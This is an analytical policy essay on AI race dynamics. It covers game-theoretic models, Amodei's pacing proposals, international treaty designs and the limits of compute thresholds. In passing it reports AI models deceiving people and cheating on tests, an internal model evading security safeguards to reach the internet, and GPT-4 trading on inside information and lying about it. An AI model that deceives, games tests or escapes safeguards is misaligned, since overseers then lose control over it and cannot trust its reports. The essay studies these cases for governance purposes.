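The game allows only two choices, while a real developer can take more or fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that includes this range. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

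The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. A winner at 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. People who find losing the race unthinkable hold a view close to an enmity of 1.

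If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all of them choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which happens at

safety = capability range ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

with a maximum of 1. The capability range is the gap between the most and least capable team possible. A range of 1 means that a team can make up for the largest possible gap by dropping all its precautions. With a larger range, cutting corners helps less.

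Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, range 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, range 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
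| 2 teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Nobody has measured enmity or the capability range for real AI developers, so these percentages are not forecasts, but comparing them is still useful. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by gambling. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and the range is large, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity and a larger capability range always reduce the danger.

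Information can make a race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak may gamble to catch up. When all teams have full information, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay ahead. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity. A comfortable lead therefore makes the race safer, but only because the leader uses it to take more precautions.

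Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a law that binds only one team, but we can work out its effect from their assumptions. Suppose there are two teams, everyone knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. At full enmity and with no law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader's government requires complete safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to about 10%.

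Whether the leader should want this law depends on enmity. At full enmity, the leader gets nothing from a rival's success, so the law cuts its expected payoff from 0.1 to 0, and the race objection is right. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2 without the law and expect a payoff of 0.2. With the law, the rival succeeds about 90% of the time and the leader values each success at half, so its expected payoff is 0.45, more than twice as high. With this lead, the law lowers the leader's expected payoff once enmity exceeds about 0.87.

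This result assumes that the rival can see the leader's position and cuts no more corners than it needs to. A rival unsure how far behind it was might cut many more. But the result does show that the objection holds only if the leader, besides wanting to win, considers a rival's success nearly as bad as a disaster.

### When the better team might still lose

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research, where luck matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it. Their model has two countries and keeps the trade-off between capability and safety, but a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness:

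chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead))

where e is about 2.718 and the lead is the difference in scores. With a decisiveness of 0, both countries have a 50% chance whatever they do. With a lead of 0.1, the country that is ahead has a 62% chance at a decisiveness of 5, a 73% chance at 10 and a 99% chance at 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is then more likely to change the result. They see this in the history of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb began to look achievable, the American government spent heavily and put speed first.

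Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. When countries can see each other's capabilities, a weak one may realize it is hopelessly behind and stop taking risks, but two close rivals may realize how close they are and drop their precautions. In the paper's main example, openness makes the race safer if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is higher.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four.

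Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology mostly extends an existing one. That describes much of frontier AI, where developers improve known methods and add computing power. Public tests also show how close the released models are, though companies keep stronger models private. High decisiveness, close rivals and visible results are a dangerous combination in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roughly as that model predicts, Sacks responded to news of a close rival, Kimi K3, by arguing more strongly against safety checks.

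The type of government also matters if democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, an assumption Emery-Xu and colleagues base on research about military casualties. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. This gives supporters of the objection a reason to treat China differently from a democracy such as France. It also means the race makes the democracy less safe than it would choose to be.

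These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both countries take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. AI fits this second case better, because the Hugging Face attack began during a test, and a laboratory in second place can have the same kind of accident.

### What the models leave out

Both models represent each competitor as a single decision-maker, but America has several frontier laboratories that race one another as well as China. A law that slowed them all equally would leave their ranking unchanged, so it could relieve the pressure they put on each other even if it did nothing about Chinese competition. The race objection holds only if the loss to China would outweigh this gain.

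The models also fix each side's capability at the start, so the leader's progress never helps the follower. But Chinese laboratories have trained smaller AI models to imitate American ones, a technique called distillation, which Chhabra says helps them stay close behind. To the extent that a rival depends on copying, slowing the leader slows the rival too. Precautions also do not always slow the leader. Protecting an AI model from theft, one of the duties in the EU's top tier, helps a leading country keep its lead.

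A larger lead may not always be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a wide gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. This is a reason to doubt that getting further ahead would make a hostile race safe.

Neither model includes deals between the competitors during the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a race in which the follower can agree not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for other discoveries from the leader. Sometimes both sides have enough reason to keep the bargain without anyone to enforce it.

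Real governments also misread each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both countries know how decisive the race is, but they acknowledge that a country might cut corners just because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes a similar problem, in which one country's reasonable precaution looks like aggression to another. Officials who hear a rival's leader talk about winning may conclude that they have to race, even if the speech was meant for domestic voters.

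Finally, both models end with one success or one disaster, and the competitors choose their precautions only once. But AI has had smaller accidents, and each one gives governments a chance to revise their estimate of *x* before the race is over. Sacks says he would act on evidence of a problem, which commits him to making such revisions.

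## The case for restraint despite the race

Many people who accept that China is close behind America, and that it matters who leads, still want strict rules for the strongest models. They think badly controlled AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. They disagree about how much time safety work needs. Some think a year or two could be enough and would mostly rely on the lead America already has. Others expect it to take many years, and they want an agreement with China because no American lead is that long.

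### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models speed up the development of their own successors.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the time. He compares studying the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people, cheat on tests and attack computers, so researchers can now examine these failures directly. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models act as people intend.

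His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, and find ways to verify that everyone complies.

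A company can take only the first step alone. Anthropic committed to that step in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei concedes that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. For example, competitors that agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator whom a company has invited in can report a broken promise but cannot fine anyone. Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, partly meets this objection by asking for legislation. Amodei proposes five principles:

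- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test the models.
- All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model has to wait before it can help build its successors.
- A qualified agency blocks the training or use of models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

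The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent. This power is much broader than the one in the bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

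Amodei wants a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments. Lifland (2026) says in the group's reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the science of assessing these risks is not good enough yet. He would still rather leave the decision to the government than to companies judging their own products.

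### How the waiting period would work

Companies already use AI to improve AI in many ordinary ways, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement, and the successor could then do the same. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that no company should let it happen. He would use the waiting period to separate ordinary uses from this extreme. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

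Research could continue during the wait with the help of the previous model, so the delay would usually be shorter than the wait. Suppose a laboratory would need 150 days to build its next model with help from its old one, or 100 days with help from its new one. If it has to wait 60 days before using the new model, it finishes 40% of the job at the old speed in that time. The other 60% takes 60 days at the new speed. The total is 120 days instead of 100, so the 60-day wait delays the next model by 20 days.

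The delay from waiting grows steeply once AI does most of the research. Suppose a job would take 100 days with the old model and only 10 with the new one. During a 60-day wait, the laboratory finishes 60% of the job with the old model. It then finishes the rest in four days with the new one, so the job takes 64 days instead of 10.

| Length of the wait | Days to the next model if AI helps a little | Days to the next model if AI does most of the work |
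|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 14 days | 105 | 23 |
| 60 days | 120 | 64 |
| 90 days | 130 | 91 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Amodei calls the rule a speed limit. It would barely slow a company whose models help only modestly, but it would greatly slow one whose models could build their successors in days. It would also give evaluators time to study a new model before it starts working on the next one. Lifland's group likes the idea but wants a longer wait, because its forecasts suggest that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months.

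The rule would be difficult to write. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might split one large improvement into many that are each too small to trigger the wait. Lifland's forecast generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The rule also has to separate research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, though much research does both. For example, a method that gets models to follow instructions more reliably makes them safer but also more useful for research. Regulators could not settle such cases from outside, which is one reason the waiting period depends on the embedded evaluators.

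### What Anthropic has done without a law

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer.

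Anthropic postponed the start of the main training of its next models from November to at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It plans to use the time to improve alignment and to protect the models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy them. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

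Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of its capabilities work.

These steps set Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The wait may set Anthropic back less than it appears to, since research continues, and Lifland's group expects the training delay to matter much less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept it up. Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support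 the idea that investors will always punish caution.

Many safety advocates were unimpressed. Earlier in November, more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and some argue that it has pushed the rest of the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

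Amodei answers that a leading company can pull its competitors toward better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, also leads others to pursue it. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. The hiring effect is also likely to be much weaker on Chinese laboratories, which mostly recruit from a different pool.

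OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But because this restraint is voluntary, each company can end it when it chooses. The day before Amodei's second essay came out, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, according to Constantin.

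### Can the American lead pay for caution?

Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and can protect its position in other ways than by rushing. In September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop chip smuggling and China's remote use of chips in foreign data centers. In November he backed three bills on the subject, according to Mowshowitz. The controls would keep China from catching up while American companies gave up part of their lead to work on safety. Anthropic made the same case in its scenarios for 2028, saying that democracies' main task is not to squander the advantage in computing power they already have.

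Sacks argues that America must develop AI quickly to stay ahead, but its lead also depends on how fast China moves. If chip controls slowed China by three months, America could in principle slow down by three months and be just as far ahead.

According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, but in September he hoped to gain an extra year or two. The present lead is too short for that, so it would have to grow, or China would have to slow down as well. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that counting months understates the American advantage, since the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

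Chip controls could also make Amodei's third step harder. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. Beijing would probably have objected to chip controls whatever Amodei wrote about pacing. But the difficulty Xiang identified is real, because a country has little reason to help verify an agreement it expects will keep it behind.

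### Why some people think a deal is necessary

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Amodei says that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks very small. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, and thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that an agreement with China is likely to be necessary.

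He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. He would then negotiate very hard for an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits of the technology.

Lifland and Amodei are closer on what to do if diplomacy fails. If China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This resembles Amodei's plan, except that Lifland would first pause and make a serious attempt at a deal. Lifland's approach would use up part of America's lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. Amodei's would continue developing, though more slowly, a technology that Lifland thinks nobody yet knows how to make safe.

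### Would winning the race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman offer another reason to prefer a deal. Some people want America to race to superintelligence because it would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if that is true, the race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is winning.

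A rival that expects to be permanently at America's mercy has a strong reason to sabotage American laboratories, or even start a war, before they succeed. An AI powerful enough to defeat another great power could also overwhelm its own developers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even if America won and kept control, the few people who commanded the system might be too powerful for courts or elections to restrain. All three dangers grow with the size of the advantage America is racing to gain, which is a reason for restraint.

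Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. The two-country game is a trust dilemma when the danger *x* is 6 and losing scores −10.

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman's argument uses the same numbers. A country that holds back while its rival races gets −16 points, compared with −7 if both race, so racing can be the better choice when there is no deal, even if it is disastrous compared with a deal. Their argument is therefore a strong case for seeking an agreement, but it does not show that America should stop without one. Even Stefan Bauschard, who criticizes Amodei's talk of an AI race in *The Race to What?* (2026), agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

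The reply assumes that it matters who wins. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to still control AI that is powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else. If nobody could control such a system, Americans would be no better off winning the race than losing it. The United States should then hold back even if China does not, though it would still want to persuade China to stop.

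Someone can also reject Katzke and Futerman's premise that leading in AI will bring a decisive military advantage. A senator, for example, might expect faster growth and better cyber defenses instead.

### What an agreement might contain

The treaty proposals differ mainly in how much they would stop. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one of the strictest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Lifland names it among the deals he would like America to pursue. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. That limit on training is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used about 38 times as much compute as the proposal would allow.

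The limit is so low because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. For the same reason, the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI applications that are safe. To check compliance, inspectors would track AI chips and verify what their owners use them for. Chips are much easier to find than software, since only a few companies can make the advanced ones and large data centers need a lot of electricity. A research ban is much harder to verify, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

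Other proposals would let development continue within limits. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would inspect and audit AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute, and could restrict how companies release their models. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Parekh points out that this proposal doesn't specify a role for governments or a means of enforcement.

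Anthropic has suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause development. According to Scientific American, the proposal was loosely modeled on the arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on those missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 of them and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can verify a ban, though the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

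An agreement also has to be worth signing for the country that is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks America should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get China to accept mutual limits. Salib would give up pressure on China's AI industry in exchange for a deal, whereas Amodei sees chip controls as a way to protect a lead that America should keep. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to start by sharing their worries about losing control of AI and discussing steps to moderate its speed. It did not expect a treaty from their first talks.

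### Preparing to slow down before deciding to

Some advocates think governments should build the means to slow AI down before deciding whether to do so. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. More than 1,300 employees had signed it by August, when the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published an assessment of it.

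IFP breaks the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and an option to slow down is a good response. It finds the most evidence for the first. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. There was less evidence that partial automation had already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's tests pointed to an acceleration, but those of the independent group Epoch AI did not.

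Given this uncertainty, IFP recommends conditional pacing. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to getting existing AI into wider use. For instance, a laboratory whose models had begun redesigning their own training methods might have to use some of its chips to serve customers. AI could still improve faster than it does today.

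For now, IFP proposes 23 preparatory measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and laws requiring companies to disclose more about automated research. Under others, the government and industry would develop ways to check what AI chips are doing, offer prizes for better methods and build a data center whose activities outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants joint guidelines with China and tighter chip controls.

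Paying for verification research addresses part of the race objection because it does not slow any American developer down. It therefore meets one of IFP's criteria, that a measure should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. Without that research, neither government could safely sign a deal, even if both wanted one.

People who already consider the danger severe have less reason to be satisfied, because preparation takes time and they think little is left. A data center takes years to plan and build, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted fully automated AI research by 2028. IFP itself asks how much time policymakers will have to act if progress remains exponential. Lifland would therefore pause first, to give governments time to build the tools.

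## Whether a legal threshold can track capability

Governments need a way to decide which models their rules cover, whether they slow AI down now or only prepare to. Nearly all the laws and bills so far start with the amount of compute used to train a model. Defenders of this measure think it is good enough for a first selection, while critics think it misses too much even for that.

### Why legislators count operations

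*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) defends compute thresholds in detail. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, so a developer cannot avoid the measure altogether. A regulator can set the threshold as a single number and check the computing used against it after training. Because that much computing costs millions of dollars, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without the need for a special exemption.

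Training compute is also related to what a model can do. A model's "loss", its error when predicting data it has not seen before, falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical skills improve less predictably. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no arithmetic problems right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring. If a model adds numbers whose sum has five digits and gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 70% accuracy per digit that rises to 17%, and at 90% to 59%. The skill improves steadily, but a test that marks only complete answers shows a leap. Pistillo and colleagues reply that complete answers are often what matters. For example, an attack on a computer system usually fails if one step is wrong. A regulator who knows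 a model's training compute can therefore predict its loss fairly well but its dangerous abilities only roughly.

For this reason, defenders of compute thresholds want to use compute to select models for scrutiny, then rely on tests to reach a decision. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models, but that it should not alone determine what precautions a developer takes. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want every threshold to have a procedure for updating it. If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork.

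The AI researcher Sara Hooker thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her argument: the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, more compute does not always mean more risk, and people can add abilities to a model by how they use it. The first two points only slightly weaken the defense of thresholds as a filter, because a filter can tolerate false alarms. The third is more serious, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold never gets a closer look.

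### How far 10^25 drifts

Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. At that rate, three years bring four doublings, a 16-fold gain. A developer could then use about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that originally took 10^25. A new model just under the 10^25 threshold would be about as capable as one that took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP when the law was written, which exceeds the American threshold.

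Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The table assumes that both trends continue, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that costs, chip supply and engineering limits could slow the growth in compute.

| Years after the law sets the threshold | Compute needed to match the original 10^25 model | Largest training run, starting from 10^25 |
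|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 to 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 |

The two trends call for opposite corrections. If a legislature is worried about a particular danger, such as a model that helps people make a pathogen, it should lower the threshold every year, because models need less and less training compute to gain that ability. It should raise the threshold if it wants to watch only the most advanced models, because those keep using more compute. The EU AI Act mixes the two aims. It justifies its top tier by the danger of the models in it, but defines the tier by comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

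### Strong models from modest training runs

Better algorithms eventually help everyone, but a developer can also deliberately get a strong model out of a modest training run. Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to do this: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or use far more computing than usual when the model runs.

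After the main training run, developers can improve a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples), writing better prompts, or teaching it to use tools. Pistillo and colleagues report that many of these improvements are worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some are worth more than a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, but that helps little if a technique adds 1% to the total compute and far more than 1% to what the model can do.

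A developer who reuses or expands an existing model benefits from the computing used to train it. Whether that earlier computing counts toward a threshold depends on the law, and there is no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final main training run. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on that run and 3 × 10^25 on later training, its model is under a 10^26 threshold if only the main run counts, but over it if both count.

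Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a strong one, is harder to deal with. Say a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters generated a trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. EU law counts computing used to generate training data, but the total is still 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the EU threshold. The small model will not match the large one in everything, but it may be close in the skills the company cares about.

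Developers and users can also add computing when the model runs. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a better than 99% chance in 100. An attacker can easily tell which attempt worked by running each one. For a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 100,000 tokens per attempt, all 100 attempts take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of what it took to train a model of that size, and no current threshold counts computing used this way. In a larger illustration from Ansari, an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass needs only 10^24 for one that reasons at length and samples repeatedly.

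Other systems never needed much compute. DeepMind's protein model, AlphaFold, took minimal compute to train compared with a frontier language model. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that in some scientific fields a compute threshold may place no practical limit on what people can build.

The leading laboratories use these same methods on top of very large training runs, so they stay above the threshold. The threshold is more likely to miss specialized systems and followers, such as a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model or a foreign laboratory that imitates an American one. A compute threshold is therefore fairly good at finding the developers likely to reach a new dangerous ability first, but poor at finding everyone who has it two years later. Even finding the first developers this way depends on the leaders continuing to outspend the rest. Ansari thinks training compute already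 doesn't determine capability at the frontier, though he still considers thresholds useful for a first screening.

### How many models qualify, and the argument over the EU's number

A filter also fails if it catches too many models for anyone to examine. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time they wrote. They knew of none above 10^26. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and it estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, exceeded 10^26. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate most of these figures.

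Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch estimated that developers announced about two models above 10^25 every month in 2024. At that pace, the count would rise from 30 in the middle of 2025 to about 114 by the end of 2028, so it would pass the low end of the first range without any acceleration.

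For the AI Office's small evaluation unit, that is a reason to raise the EU threshold. The Commission can raise or lower it without a new act of parliament. If the threshold were 10^26, a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed dangerous, and its developer would not have to rebut that presumption. France and Germany, which hope their own AI developers will grow, have long wanted lighter duties. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the two countries and Italy preferred codes of conduct to binding rules for models of this kind.

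Anything that makes dangerous abilities easier to develop is a reason not to raise the threshold. If the threshold is too low, companies with harmless models can use rebuttal to escape the rules, but they have to prove their case. Designation can bring in dangerous models that a high threshold misses, but a small office has to discover them without anyone being obliged to report them. For catastrophic risks, setting the threshold too low is the less serious mistake.

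Ansari cites Erben and colleagues' method for defining, measuring and updating the EU's compute threshold, and calls it the most technically detailed defense of the threshold. The method covers only training and leaves open how to enforce rules on the computing done when a model is used. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations.

### A frontier that moves with the models

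Lawmakers can avoid constantly updating a threshold by defining the top tier relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Kumar and Manning examined a version based on compute, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, few enough for a regulator with a small staff to handle.

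A moving definition suits a regulator who mainly wants to watch for new dangers, but it works badly for old ones. A model that can break into well-protected systems does not become harmless after a year because its rivals have improved, although defenders may have repaired the flaws it used to find. A developer also can't tell whether its own model still qualifies without knowing how good other companies' models are, and the strongest of those may be unreleased.

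Revenue and spending are easier to look up, but a rule based on them can miss a small firm with a very capable model. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues thought thresholds based on general facts about a developer, such as headcount, were undesirable under present conditions. They thought compute was the most attractive cost-based measure, but best combined with others. They found thresholds based on test results or a model's actual effects on the public promising but hard to apply.

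Some researchers would go further and combine many measures into a weighted score. Watson, according to Ansari, proposes this. The score could include the computing a model uses when it runs and the software that turns it into an agent, both of which present laws leave out. But it would also give companies more to argue about. If an extra point for long reasoning put a model in the top class, its developer would dispute the weight of that point, and a court could not determine the right weight by measurement.

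A regulator could instead watch how models run. Ansari rated 20 methods for this, such as monitoring requests, verifying which model is answering them, and cutting off access. Commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none as adequate against a state with advanced skills that runs the model itself. People who download a model can also remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. Monitoring requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run.

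### How good are the tests?

Capability tests check for danger directly, so they are the natural second stage after a compute filter. Regulation would then depend mostly on these tests, because a model that passes is exempt. But testers can miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning or with better prompts, or a tendency that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Pistillo and colleagues recall that at the British government's AI summit that November, the research group Apollo Research showed the model trading on inside information and then lying about it, though nobody had told it to do either.

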